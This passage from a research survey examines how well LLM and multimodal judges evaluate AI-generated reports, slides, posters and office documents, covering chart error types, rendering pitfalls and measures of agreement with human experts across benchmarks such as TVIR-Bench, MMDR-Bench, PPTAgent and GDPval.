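|---|---|
| Misidentified entity | A photo of one car model described as another |
| Reference or mapping drift | The sales chart described as a chart of charging stations, and the reverse |
| Detail error | 310,000 read as 370,000 |
| Conflict with logic or knowledge | A fall in sales given as proof of growing demand |
| Omission | A required comparison left out |

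The report on Japan that mixed up its three images contains a mapping error. This error was easy to catch because the judge had a written answer key. Without the key, the judge would have to inspect the images and keep track of their numbers, and the mix-up would be less obvious because the images share the theme of Japan's economy and population.

The key is much less useful for errors of detail, because its writer would have to guess which details reports will get wrong.

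Huang and colleagues sorted only reports that the judge had marked as failing, so their categories cannot show how often the judge misses each kind of error. If the judge is better at detecting swapped figures than misread numbers, swapped figures will look more common than they are. Measuring the detection rate would require planting known errors in correct reports.

### A decorative figure that adds nothing

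A stock photo of a charging station may be sharp, relevant and correctly captioned but add nothing to an argument about sales. The same is true of a pie chart that repeats the four values from the bar chart above it. Neither contains a factual error, so the judge will object only if the rubric includes a criterion for what a figure contributes.

The studies of chart errors don't measure how often judges detect decorative figures. The eight questions used to clean ChartNet are about how a chart is drawn and whether it matches its data, and PRISMM-Bench contains only inconsistencies. The closest evidence comes from VisJudge-Bench, where one of the six qualities scored is insight discovery, or how well a chart reveals patterns, trends or outliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for insight discovery were off by an average of 1.154 points on the five-point scale, its largest error on any of the qualities.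 Claude 4 Sonnet was off by 0.832 points on insight discovery and 0.679 on design style. These results are consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o differed most from experts on whether text and image add to each other.

Some rubrics may even reward decorative charts. In TVIR-Bench, for example, a redundant pie chart could raise a report's variety rating. Evaluators could test for this by adding such a chart to a finished report and grading it again to see whether the score rises.

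### What checking the code and data adds

Systems usually make charts by writing code that plots a table of data. An evaluator with access to the code and the table can find errors that aren't visible in the picture.

Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026), in *VisAudit*, planted ten kinds of flaw in the plotting code of correct charts. The right-hand column here follows from the definitions of the flaws and is not a measured result:

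| Planted flaw | Visible in the picture alone? |
|---|---|
| Missing legend | Usually |
| Wrong title | Only if it conflicts with the labels |
| Wrong chart type | Sometimes |
| Axis that cuts off a data point | Sometimes |
| Wrong axis label | Rarely |
| Changed value | Rarely |
| Legend labels swapped | Rarely |
| Data of two series swapped | Rarely |
| Series left out | Rarely |
| Colour that contradicts the chart's description | No |

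If a chart swaps the sales of two car makers, it will look normal to anyone who does not already know the numbers. Comparing the chart with its source table reveals the error immediately.

Liu and colleagues gave models the flawed chart and, depending on the set-up, the source table, a correct summary of what the chart should show, and the code. The models could edit and run the code, look at the new chart and try again. When they had to find the flaws themselves, the best model fully repaired 47.4% of the charts. This standard is stricter than detection because a repair counted only if it restored every property that the flaws had changed, and 1,500 of the 1,900 flawed charts had two or three flaws.

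A model given more evidence can also find problems that are not there. Liu and colleagues therefore included 300 correct charts and found that models made unnecessary changes to some of them. Tests of judges also need correct charts, because a judge that criticises every chart would catch every planted error.

ChartNet shows how much a judge can miss by comparing only how charts look. In one task, a model writes code to reproduce a chart from its image. A judge then scores how similar the two charts look and, separately, how well the data in the code matches the original. GPT-4o's charts scored 88.2 out of 100 for similar appearance but only 48.8 for matching data. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the scores were 77.6 and 50.7. GPT-4o was also the judge, including of its own charts, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable.

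The gap may come from the judge's instructions rather than a failure to detect wrong values in the pictures. The instructions for comparing pictures award points for chart type, colours, titles, labels and the kind of data shown, but none for the values themselves. A chart with the right design and the wrong numbers could therefore get full marks, even from a judge with better vision.

If the evaluator has the correct table, finding a wrong value may not require a language model. Liu and colleagues use a program to compare the values, labels and other properties of each repaired chart with the original. The program treats two numbers as equal only if they are almost identical, so 310,000 would not count as a match for 370,000. An LLM judge is still useful for deciding whether a title is misleading or whether a chart type suits the argument.

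Checking the code cannot replace looking at the chart, because working code can still produce overlapping labels. The code can also contain data that the chart does not display, so Kondic and colleagues tell their model to include only what is visible in the picture when it extracts a table. And if a system invented the figure of 350,000 for the third quarter, the code, table and chart will all match, so a judge can find the error only by checking the original source.

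Many systems deliver a report without the code or data behind its charts. A judge can then extract a table from the chart image or redraw the chart with a standard design. Tonglet and colleagues compared six ways to help models with misleading charts, and these two worked, raising accuracy by up to 19.6 percentage points. A table has no axis to truncate, so the drop from 350,000 to 310,000 appears as an 11% fall. But both methods depend on the judge reading the numbers correctly. If it copies 310,000 as 370,000, the table and the redrawn chart will both show sales rising in every quarter.

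## Judging layout and design from rendered pages

Turning a chart into a table removes a misleading axis, but it also discards how the chart looks on the page. To assess layout and design, evaluators render the document, saving each page as an image of how it would appear on a screen or in print. A multimodal judge can then score the images directly.

Researchers have compared such judges with people mostly on slides, posters and office documents, which are shorter than research reports and depend more on design. The best of these judges agree with people fairly well on appearance. There is much less evidence that they can tell whether a figure supports the argument.

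### From file to score

Rendering can introduce faults. *From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control* (2026), which presents a method for generating scientific posters, renders web pages in an automated browser and PowerPoint files in LibreOffice, a free office suite. All its automatic scores are based on the resulting image, so they are fair only if readers would see the same thing. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of workplace tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that their automated grader lacks some of the fonts people used, so some files render differently. If the substitute font is slightly wider, the title of the sales chart might spill over the bars, and the grader would penalise a fault that readers with the original font would not see.

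The resolution of a page image limits which details a judge can see. *DocReward* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score the structure and style of documents and limited its input to 300,000 pixels. If that limit applies to each page, an A4 page shrinks to about 460 by 650 pixels, and lowercase letters in 10-point type are about four pixels high. The model could see margins, headings and probably the shorter last bar of the sales chart, but it would struggle to read "310,000" beside it.

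Cropping a page makes small type larger but hides the rest of the page, so a judge also needs the full page to assess its balance. *Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that models often hallucinated when they checked a poster's layout, so its poster generator gives the checking model one panel at a time, along with an example of overflowing text and an example of a good layout. On five test papers, a version without the two examples still left some text overflowing and failed to flag large blank areas.

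A judge that scores a long document one page at a time can't compare a chart on page 3 with a claim on page 12. Giving it every page at once allows that comparison but leaves it more to search, and the models tested on PRISMM-Bench found fewer contradictions when given whole papers than when given only the conflicting parts. *PresentBench* (2026) argues that giving a slide deck a single overall score is too demanding for the judge and proposes detailed rubrics instead.

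Evaluators usually average the page scores, which can hide a serious fault. If 19 slides score 4 out of 5 and the slide with the sales chart is unreadable and scores 1, the deck still averages 3.85. Reporting the lowest page score alongside the average would reveal the problem.

Average scores can also leave out documents that the generator failed to complete. *PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan et al., 2025) tested several versions of a slide generator. The version with the highest design score, 3.34 out of 5, completed only 43% of its decks. Counting each failure as zero lowers its score to 1.43.

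### Slides

PPTEval, the judging method in *PPTAgent*, uses GPT-4o to score each slide from 1 to 5 for content and design, and the whole deck for coherence. Four graduate students scored 250 decks, 50 real and 200 generated by PPTAgent or a baseline system, to validate PPTEval. The students looked at slide images, scored them individually and then agreed on final scores. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.90 for design, 0.70 for content and 0.55 for coherence.

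However, the students and the scoring model judged different material. In the published prompts, one model looks at a slide and describes it, and the scorer reads that description. For coherence, the scorer reads a summary of content extracted from the deck. The 0.90 is therefore evidence that a written description can be good enough for judging design, not that a model can score page images directly.

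The design rubric may also make agreement easier, because most people and models can see whether a slide has colours and icons. It gives 2 points to a readable slide in black and white, 3 to one with basic colours but no images, icons or shapes, and 4 to one with harmonious colours and some of these elements. A black-and-white slide could get 2 out of 5 even if it had a clear and accurate sales chart.

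The low correlation for coherence could come from the missing images, the difficulty of judging coherence, or both. The scorer had less information than the students did, and the students agreed less with one another on coherence than on design (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 against 0.61).

A newer comparison found higher agreement. *InfoVis* (2026), an October paper on generating slides as images, had pairs of annotators rank the outputs of five systems and compared the rankings with scores from GPT-4.1. Because the slides are already images, no conversion step can make the judge see something different from what the annotators see. For slides generated from a text prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on 91.24% of 548 pairs.

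That percentage leaves out every pair that either side called a tie, apparently about a quarter of the total. The systems ranged from GPT-Image-2 to much smaller open models, so many of the remaining pairs were probably easy to judge. The annotators ranked these slides on aesthetics and on how well they followed instructions. Neither criterion would catch invented sales figures unless the instructions supplied the right ones.

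### Posters

Pang and colleagues evaluate posters in two ways, using 100 machine learning papers and their authors' own posters. In the first, GPT-4o scores the poster image from 1 to 5 on six criteria, three for appearance (layout, engagement and the quality of visual elements) and three for information (clarity, completeness and logical flow).

The second method, PaperQuiz, tests how well the poster communicates the paper. OpenAI's o3 writes 100 multiple-choice questions about the paper, and six multimodal models answer them from the poster alone. Fifty "verbatim" questions cover details such as datasets and results, and fifty "interpretive" questions cover the main ideas. The models must point to the part of the poster that supports each answer, or reply "NA" if they find no support.

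| Version | Average of the six criteria | Verbatim answers correct | Interpretive answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 3.90 | 67.20% | 65.05% |
| Authors' poster | 3.77 | 54.93% | 63.37% |
| Poster by Pang and colleagues' system, using GPT-4o | 3.72 | 51.06% | 65.35% |
| Web-page poster by GPT-4o, without figures | 3.52 | 50.23% | 62.96% |
| Poster drawn as an image by GPT-4o | 2.33 | 39.93% | 60.43% |

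The judge scored the original papers, which average 22.6 pages, higher than the posters their authors had designed. It also rated the papers slightly higher for engagement, 2.80 against 2.70, though a conference visitor with two minutes to spare would surely prefer a poster. The judge gave the posters without figures 3.53 for the quality of their visual elements, although that criterion mainly concerns figures, charts and images.

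The quiz also gives no credit for information that appears only in a figure, because o3 writes the questions from the paper's text, converted to Markdown, and its instructions require each question to be answerable from explicit text in the paper. This makes it less surprising that the figureless posters came within 3 points of the authors' posters overall.

Many of the interpretive questions also seem easy to guess. The posters that GPT-4o drew as images scored only 1.05 out of 5 for clarity because so much of their text was garbled, yet models reading them answered 60.43% of the interpretive questions correctly. Scores also depend heavily on which model reads the poster. On the authors' posters, three proprietary models averaged 77.55% on these questions and three open models averaged 49.19%, so a low score may reflect a weak model rather than a bad poster.

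Pang and colleagues also adjust the quiz score for length:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + 1 / max(1, L / W))

Here L is the length of the poster's text and W is the median length for authors' posters. The formula doubles the score of a poster of median length or shorter, and multiplies the score by 1.5 for a poster twice the median length. This adjustment moves the authors' posters (111.78) well above the original papers (71.52). But it rewards brevity rather than good use of figures, and the posters without figures still score 108.13.

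For the human check, only one PhD student took the quiz, using posters for five papers. Pang and colleagues describe the student's results as consistent with the models' but give no coefficient. They also report no agreement figure for the six-criterion judge. Later work has nevertheless adopted both methods. *Any2Poster* (2026) uses the six criteria and a similar quiz, and *From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control*, published in September 2026, still uses GPT-4o from 2024 for the six-criterion scores.

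### Office documents

DocReward is better validated, but on a narrower question. Liu and colleagues took Word documents and had language models produce new versions with the same text but different formatting. Three PhD students ranked the versions by structure and style, which gave 1,443 pairs. The students agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.834.

| Judge | Accuracy when comparing two documents | Accuracy when scoring each separately |
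|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| DocReward-7B | Not applicable | 82.3% |

General models were much worse than a small specialised one at a task that requires no subject knowledge. GPT-5 and DocReward-7B both did worse on scientific documents, probably the category closest to illustrated research reports. GPT-5 chose correctly in 57% of those pairs, and DocReward-7B in 67%.

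DocReward was also useful for choosing among versions of a document. Each method picked one of eight versions, and an annotator compared the methods' picks. DocReward's picks won 60.8% of their comparisons, GPT-5's won 37.7%, and random picks won 24.6%.

Some of the lead may come from recognising documents made by people. In training, Liu and colleagues always labelled the human original as better than a generated version, and the test set also includes originals. The students had an advantage over the judges, because they knew which version was the original and used it as a reference. Having that reference seems to matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues gave a commercial model the original alongside two generated versions, the model agreed with experts on 92.5% of 120 pairs.

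The test deliberately excludes accuracy by using the same text for both documents in a pair. A neatly formatted report that falsely claims sales rose in every quarter should beat a messy copy with the same text. That is the right answer to the question the students were asked, but it doesn't show whether the report is trustworthy.

### Workplace files

GDPval comes closer to how people judge documents at work. Its public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, with outputs that include slide decks, spreadsheets and PDFs. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled files, taking over an hour per comparison on average. A grader based on GPT-5 made the same kind of comparison and agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. A tie earns at least half credit under this measure, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score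 at least 50%.

The grader and the experts assessed the same files, but the pages did not always look the same because of the missing fonts. The grader also has no internet access and can run only Python code. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 tasks that the grader often could not grade or was unlikely to grade reliably, so its agreement with the experts across all 220 tasks could be lower. They recommend expert comparison over the automated grader.

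The experts considered accuracy, instructions and appearance together, so the 65.7% figure doesn't show how well the grader assesses layout or charts on their own. This is also unclear for the judges in a successor, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which turns blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings. A panel of judges makes the comparisons, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The ratings show which systems the panel prefers, but only a separate comparison with experts could show whether it prefers them for good reasons.

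GDPval also offers evidence that models produce better documents when they inspect the rendered pages. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The new instructions also covered fonts, special characters and file conversion, so inspection accounts for only part of the improvement.

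### Measuring layout with a program

A program can detect some layout faults without an LLM judge. It can read the position of each box in a PowerPoint file and calculate whether two boxes overlap, whether their edges line up and whether anything extends beyond the slide. It can also calculate the contrast between text and background. These measurements take little compute and give the same result every time.

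It is less clear how well measurements of overlap, alignment and contrast match people's opinions. None of the validation studies above compares both these measurements and a multimodal judge with the same human ratings. Zheng and colleagues compared PPTEval with three older metrics, but these measure text fluency and the similarity of text or images to a reference, so their weak correlation with PPTEval is not evidence against measuring layout.

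The closest evidence comes from DocReward (Liu et al.), which tested adding the text of each page and the coordinates of every piece of text to the page images. On a subset of the test pairs, the larger model's accuracy fell from 87.94% to 84.41%. Exact positions evidently did not help a model that already had the page images, but a separate formula based on those positions might still do well.

A more general image measure can be badly wrong. Pang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each generated poster was to the one made by the paper's authors. The posters with garbled text scored highest, at 0.76, because they had the overall look of a poster and the measure does not check whether the text is readable.

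Simple geometric checks can also misjudge a layout. A label placed on a bar overlaps it on purpose, and a program has to distinguish this from a caption that covers the bar by accident. In PowerPoint files, text can spill out of its box while the box stays in the right place. The spill would be visible in the rendered slide, but a program that checks only box positions would miss it.

A program should probably check for blank pages, cut-off content and low contrast, while an LLM judge decides whether an overlap is intentional or a layout is confusing. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to do both kinds of check.

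### Does a good-looking page support its argument?

Suppose a slide shows the correct chart of electric vehicle sales under the title "Sales rose in every quarter", with harmonious colours and large labels. Nothing in PPTEval's design rubric would lower the slide's score. The content rubric reserves the top score for slides whose images and text complement each other. However, the scorer reads a description that only has to cover how well the images relate to the slide's theme, and a sales chart fits a slide about sales.

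Results from GDPval suggest that in real work, too, the model with the best-looking output may not be the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on following instructions and calculating correctly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate against human professionals was 48% for PowerPoint files but 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different formats tend to involve different occupations and tasks, so the gap cannot be due to appearance alone.

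A figure's appearance can still give a reader good reason to doubt it. A chart with unreadable labels can't support a claim, whatever its data, and careless formatting may be a sign of careless work. Good formatting is much weaker evidence that a figure is correct, because it shows only that the figure is readable.

A modified PaperQuiz could test whether a page communicates what its figures show. Evaluators would write questions that can be answered correctly only by reading a figure, such as "In which quarter did sales fall?" On the slide with the false title, a model that reads the chart should answer "the fourth", while one that relies on the title should answer "none". Evaluators would also need to repeat the quiz with the chart covered to see how many answers the models could guess.

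## How agreement with human experts is measured

Benchmark developers test a judge by having people rate some of the same reports and comparing the two sets of scores. For TVIR-Bench, the judge's average scores for the eight systems had a correlation of over 0.99 with the human averages. But when the judge compared two reports on the same task, it disagreed with the human raters on more than one pair in five. The correlation mostly shows whether the judge can rank systems, so the pairwise result is more relevant to someone with a single report to check.

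### Three measures of agreement

The pairwise agreement rate (PAR) is the share of report pairs on which two evaluators have the same preference. Suppose three systems each write a report on the electric vehicle market. The judge scores the reports 80, 70 and 60, and the experts score them 75, 58 and 66. Both put the first report above the other two, but they disagree about the second and third, so the PAR is 2/3, or 67%. With eight systems, each task gives 28 pairs. PAR never compares reports on different tasks, so scoring every report on an easy topic generously doesn't lower a judge's PAR.

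To compute system-level correlation, evaluators average each system's scores across all tasks, once for the judge and once for the humans, and correlate the two lists of averages. Eight systems give only eight data points, no matter how many reports were scored. The Pearson version, which the benchmarks call OPC, measures how close the data points are to a straight line. The Spearman version, OSC, compares only the order of the systems. Both benchmarks multiply the result by 100. A judge that scored every system exactly 20 points higher than the humans did would still have a perfect correlation.

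Neither measure allows for luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between reports would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance agreement, a PAR of 73.5% becomes (0.735 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.47, slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This assumes that there are no ties and that each report in a pair is equally likely to win. For ratings on a scale, quadratic-weighted kappa also weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

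### The TVIR-Bench study

Ma and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with master's degrees and relevant knowledge of the subjects. Three annotators independently evaluated each report from the eight systems that produce figures. For all 100 tasks, that makes 800 reports and 2,400 evaluations, or 120 per annotator if they shared the work equally. The column for agreement above chance is a conversion that assumes no ties:

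| Comparison | PAR | Above chance | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans, text | 70.00% | 0.40 | 99.12 | 97.62 |
| Judge and humans, visuals | 81.07% | 0.62 | 99.42 | 100.00 |
| Judge and humans, overall | 78.39% | 0.57 | 99.73 | 97.62 |
| Humans with one another, overall | 74.20% | 0.48 | – | – |

With eight systems, a Spearman correlation of 97.62 means the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent systems. On visuals, the judge and the humans put all eight systems in the same order.

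The pairwise rates may come from fewer than 100 tasks. Comparing eight systems on 100 tasks gives 2,800 pairs, but all three judge-human rates are whole multiples of 1/560, as they would be with 20 tasks (560 pairs). So are three other rates that compare two judge models. If the study had used all 2,800 pairs, all six rates would fit this pattern by chance only about once in 15,000 times. Rates from 20 tasks would still be useful, but less precise than the size of the full study suggests.

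The only rate for agreement between humans is the overall one, so we can't tell whether 81.07% on visuals is better or worse than two people would manage. The visual rate also covers the average of five metrics, so it would not show differences between them. For example, a judge might be good at noticing that a report has too few charts but poor at checking those charts against their sources.

### Why averages can agree when single reports don't

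A judge can rank systems almost perfectly while scoring individual reports badly. For example, suppose the systems differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge and a human each give a report a score equal to the system's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and their errors are independent.

The expected correlation is the variance the two scores share divided by the total variance. For single reports, that is

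10² / (10² + 15²) = 100 / 325 ≈ 0.31

Averaging over 100 tasks divides the variance of the error by 100, from 225 to 2.25, and leaves the differences between systems as they were. For system averages, the correlation becomes

100 / (100 + 2.25) ≈ 0.98

The judge is equally unreliable in both calculations. If it misses a false caption in one report and scores a sound chart too harshly in another, the two errors partly cancel in the average. Someone deciding whether to publish one of those reports still faces the full error in its score.

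If the scores follow a normal distribution, the single-report correlation r also gives the expected PAR:

PAR = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.31, the judge would agree with experts on about 60% of pairs of reports, only 10 points better than chance, even though its system-level correlation would look excellent.

A judge can also get a high PAR by knowing which systems are better, without assessing the reports. In the same model, a judge that never opened a report but knew each system's true quality, and always preferred the better system, would agree with the human on about 69% of pairs. That is more than the judge that read the reports. Developers could check for this by publishing the PAR of a baseline that always picks the system with the higher average.

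Averaging removes only scoring errors that vary from report to report. If a judge overrated one system's glossy charts on every task, the bias would remain in that system's average and lower the correlation, unless the human raters had the same bias. The correlations for TVIR-Bench are therefore evidence that its judge does not strongly favour particular systems for reasons people would reject, but poor evidence that it catches errors in the reports. If false charts were equally common in every system's reports and the judge missed them all, each system would gain about the same number of points and the correlation would hardly change.

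One outlying system can inflate a Pearson correlation. On the full benchmark, seven of the eight systems have text scores between 68.70 and 71.64, and Grok has 58.56. The gap between Grok and the rest accounts for about 95% of the variance in these scores. If human scores were distributed the same way, with Grok equally far behind but the other seven systems in random order, the expected Pearson correlation would still be about 0.95. The Spearman result is more convincing because it shows that the humans ranked those seven systems in nearly the same order as the judge.

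### Why agreement was higher on visuals

The judge's higher agreement with experts on visuals (81.07%) than on text (70.00%) may not mean that it assesses figures better than prose, because the visual pairs were probably much easier to tell apart. The systems' average visual scores range from 46.43 to 78.76, and their average text scores from 58.56 to 71.64. Of the 28 possible pairings of systems, 21 have average text scores less than 3 points apart, while only three have average visual scores that close.

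Agreement rises when one document is clearly better than the other, as the original tests of GPT-4 on chat answers showed. A judge needs little skill at reading charts to prefer a report with several good charts over one with no usable charts.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this explains. If those averages are the systems' true quality, and the judge and humans have the same level of random error, then the error level that gives a PAR of 81% on visuals would give only about 60% on text. The actual rate on text was 70%, so on this estimate the judge and the humans agreed more closely on text than on visuals, after accounting for the gaps between systems. The calculation assumes that human averages resemble the judge's and treats all other differences between reports as noise, so it cannot show that the judge is better at text. It does show that the higher rate on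 visuals can be explained without any special skill with figures.

The visual score also comes only partly from a language model, because a program scores the retrieved images. A more informative study would compare visual pairs and text pairs with similar gaps in human scores. Correlating judge and human scores among reports from the same system would be better still, because differences in quality between systems could not inflate the correlation.

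### The MMDR-Bench study

Huang and colleagues sampled pairs of reports across all 140 tasks and balanced them by overall score and type of system, to avoid easy comparisons. The twelve annotators all came from the researchers' own group and had relevant disciplinary backgrounds. Three of them assessed each pair, giving an overall preference and a coarse score, and the majority decided. TVIR-Bench's 78.39% agreement rate covers every pairing of its systems, including very unequal ones, so it cannot be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' 73.5%.

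| Evaluator | PAR with human majority | Above chance | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring prompt | 61.2% | 0.22 | 93.0 |
| Full evaluator | 73.5% | 0.47 | 96.4 |
| Without Visual Evidence Fidelity | 68.0% | 0.36 | 95.2 |
| Without MOSAIC | 70.1% | 0.40 | 95.8 |
| Humans with one another | 69.8% | 0.40 | – |

The plain prompt is a real example of the averaging effect. On pairs, its agreement with human judgments was only 11 points above chance, yet its system averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages. The full evaluator doubled that margin above chance, but raised the correlation by only 0.034. Anyone who looked only at the correlations might decide that the full evaluator was not worth using.

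Huang and colleagues removed one component of their evaluator at a time. These ablations are the most direct evidence in either benchmark that checking images brings a judge closer to human opinion. Removing Visual Evidence Fidelity, the check on how a report interprets the task's images, lowered agreement with human experts by 5.5 points. Removing MOSAIC, the check on images in the finished report, lowered it by 3.4 points. Without the fidelity check, the evaluator was still 6.8 points ahead of the plain prompt, so the image checks account for only part of its advantage.

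It is somewhat unclear what the image checks contributed. The annotators gave an overall preference, so a check can raise agreement with them without being right about any particular figure. The text-only models passed the fidelity check much less often than GPT-5.4, which passed on about 52% of tasks. If annotators also tended to prefer GPT-5.4's reports, the check would improve agreement just by separating strong systems from weak ones. An ablation restricted to pairs of reports from similar systems would help settle this.

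The precision of the rates is also unknown, because the surviving records don't include the number of pairs per task. The 95% margin of error on the 73.5% rate would be about ±7 points with one pair per task and about ±3 with five. The full and reduced evaluators judged the same pairs, so the differences between their rates could be more certain than these margins suggest, but nobody can check this without the individual results.

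### Agreeing with people more than they agree with one another

Both benchmarks report that the judge agreed with humans more often than the humans agreed with each other. This does not show that the judge is better than a human rater, because the two agreement rates may measure different things.

Huang and colleagues compared the judge with the majority vote of three annotators, which is usually steadier than any one annotator's choices and so easier to match. Suppose every annotator has the same probability of picking the generally preferred report on every pair, and their errors are independent. If two annotators agree 69.8% of the time, each must pick the preferred report about 81% of the time, and a majority of three would pick it about 91% of the time. A fourth annotator would then match the majority on about 76% of pairs, slightly more often than the judge did.

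At the other extreme, some pairs might be obvious to everyone, and annotators might choose at random on the rest. A majority vote of random choices is still random, so the fourth annotator would match it on 69.8% of pairs. The judge's 73.5% falls between the two extremes, so these numbers cannot show whether it was better or worse than one more annotator from the same group. If Ma and colleagues also combined three people's ratings before comparing them with the judge, the same reasoning gives a range of about 74% to 80% for their study, which includes their judge's 78.39%.

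Comparing the judge with individuals avoids the problem. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Alien Space of Science* for research reports written by an automated pipeline that runs experiments on an idea and writes up the results. They recruited 50 people online, screening them for a graduate degree and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 58%.

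That is a fairer test, and the judge did well. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own rate of 58%. The study also did not assess figures separately. More generally, it may show that qualified people can agree only slightly more often than chance when asked simply which report is better. The experts' 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.16, assuming no ties, where 0 is chance.

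### What Huang and colleagues disclose

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they kept only the aggregate results of their human study. They no longer have the exact number of pairs, the individual votes or a record of how they treated ties, and nobody can reconstruct how they calculated the 69.8% agreement between humans. The study may have been sound, but outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval, correct for ties or check whether agreement was lower on tasks with difficult charts.

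Huang and colleagues later ran a small pilot with two raters who were not authors. The raters compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing the systems or the evaluator's scores, and could choose either report or a tie. They gave the same answer on 13 pairs (kappa 0.466), and an author settled the other seven under the same blind conditions. Strict agreement with the evaluator was 40.0%, and ranged from 38.3% to 45.0% when the researchers varied the weights of its three modules.

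The 73.5% and 40.0% agreement rates are not directly comparable because they use different scales. The 40.0% rate allows three possible answers, so chance agreement is about a third rather than a half. Numerical scores also rarely tie exactly, so the evaluator was almost certain to count as wrong whenever the humans called a tie. Even so, 40.0% is barely above chance. With 20 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so the pilot neither confirms nor refutes the main study. The percentages also fit 60 comparisons better than 20, perhaps because the pooled figure combines three sets of verdicts on the same pairs.

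In a separate audit of images, two blinded raters assessed 48 of MOSAIC's visual judgements. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.887, which measures how well they agreed with each other, not how accurate the judge was. People who agree only moderately on which report is better can agree closely when they have one image and one narrow question. The weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it is not strictly comparable with the pilot's 0.466, but the gap is large.

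The audit provides less evidence about the judge itself. The raters endorsed all 13 statements that MOSAIC's claim-support check had accepted, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show which statements the check wrongly rejects. The audit also covers only statements that MOSAIC had linked to an image, so it could not count a false claim that MOSAIC never extracted. To measure what a judge misses, people would have to read whole reports, list every claim that conflicts with a figure, and check how many of them the judge had found.

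### When one system wins every time

Two other groups cite human ratings to support their judges, but in both studies one system was so far ahead that the judges and the human raters were almost certain to agree.

Yang and colleagues tested their report generator, Multimodal DeepResearcher, against an adapted version of the earlier system DataNarrative. Five annotators compared the two systems' reports on 20 topics. Two annotators preferred Multimodal DeepResearcher on all 20, and the others on 19, 18 and 15. Their combined verdict favoured it on every topic. GPT-4.1, which served as the judge, agreed with the annotators on 80% of topics.

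A program that always printed "Multimodal DeepResearcher" would have agreed on 100%. Kappa makes the problem visible. If the judge chose Multimodal DeepResearcher on 80% of topics and the humans chose it on all of them, chance agreement is also 80%, so

kappa = (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0

This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 judges badly. The humans didn't prefer the other report on any topic, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4.1 would recognise a topic where they did.

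The annotators were less united on visualization quality, preferring DataNarrative on four topics and calling one a tie. Those five topics would be a small test of whether the judge can tell when the usually preferred system, Multimodal DeepResearcher, has the worse charts, but Yang and colleagues report only one agreement rate, which is based on the overall verdicts. GPT-4.1 preferred Multimodal DeepResearcher's visualizations 80% of the time across all 100 topics, close to the humans' 75% on their 20, but these similar totals do not show that the judge and the humans objected to the same reports.

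Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and human evaluators rank reports from four systems, including their own EvidFuse, on six criteria. One criterion, text-chart consistency, is whether the chart supports the text paired with it, which makes the study more relevant to integration than most. With the larger of two sets of base models, EvidFuse received average consistency ranks of 1.07, 1.00 and 1.07 from humans on the three sources of topics, where 1 is best, and 1.70, 1.70 and 1.85 from GPT-4.1.

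Lin and colleagues treat the similar order of the systems as support for using an LLM judge in place of people. But the averages also show signs of disagreement. On topics from Our World in Data, the humans gave EvidFuse an average rank of 1.00, which means they put it first every time, while GPT-4.1's average of 1.70 over 20 topics means it placed EvidFuse below first on at least five of them. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the humans ranked the same set of reports identically, which someone checking a single chart and paragraph would need to know.

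The EvidFuse paper also includes human rankings for a smaller base model, but the numbers are almost identical to those from a different experiment in the paper, which compared EvidFuse with versions that lacked some of its parts. At least one of the two tables is probably a mistake, so the rankings for the larger models are safer evidence.

### Who the experts were and what they were asked

"Expert" can mean different things in these studies. TVIR-Bench covers ten domains with three annotators per report. That would take 30 people if each worked in only one domain, but the study had 20, so some must have worked in more than one. MMDR-Bench covers 19 domains, which would take 57 people on the same basis, and had 12 annotators. These annotators are educated readers with some relevant background, which is reasonable for judging whether a report is useful. However, they may not notice a wrong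 number in a chart from a neighbouring field, and even people who know the subject may not be good at spotting misleading charts.

The annotators for MMDR-Bench belonged to the group that designed the evaluator, so they may have shared its ideas about what makes a good report, such as how much citations and images should count. This could raise agreement between the annotators and the evaluator even if the annotators didn't favour particular systems. People outside the group might weigh the same qualities differently.

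The questions matter at least as much as the raters:

| Study | What raters assessed about figures | Judge-human agreement on figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Visuals, separately from text | One rate for all visual metrics |
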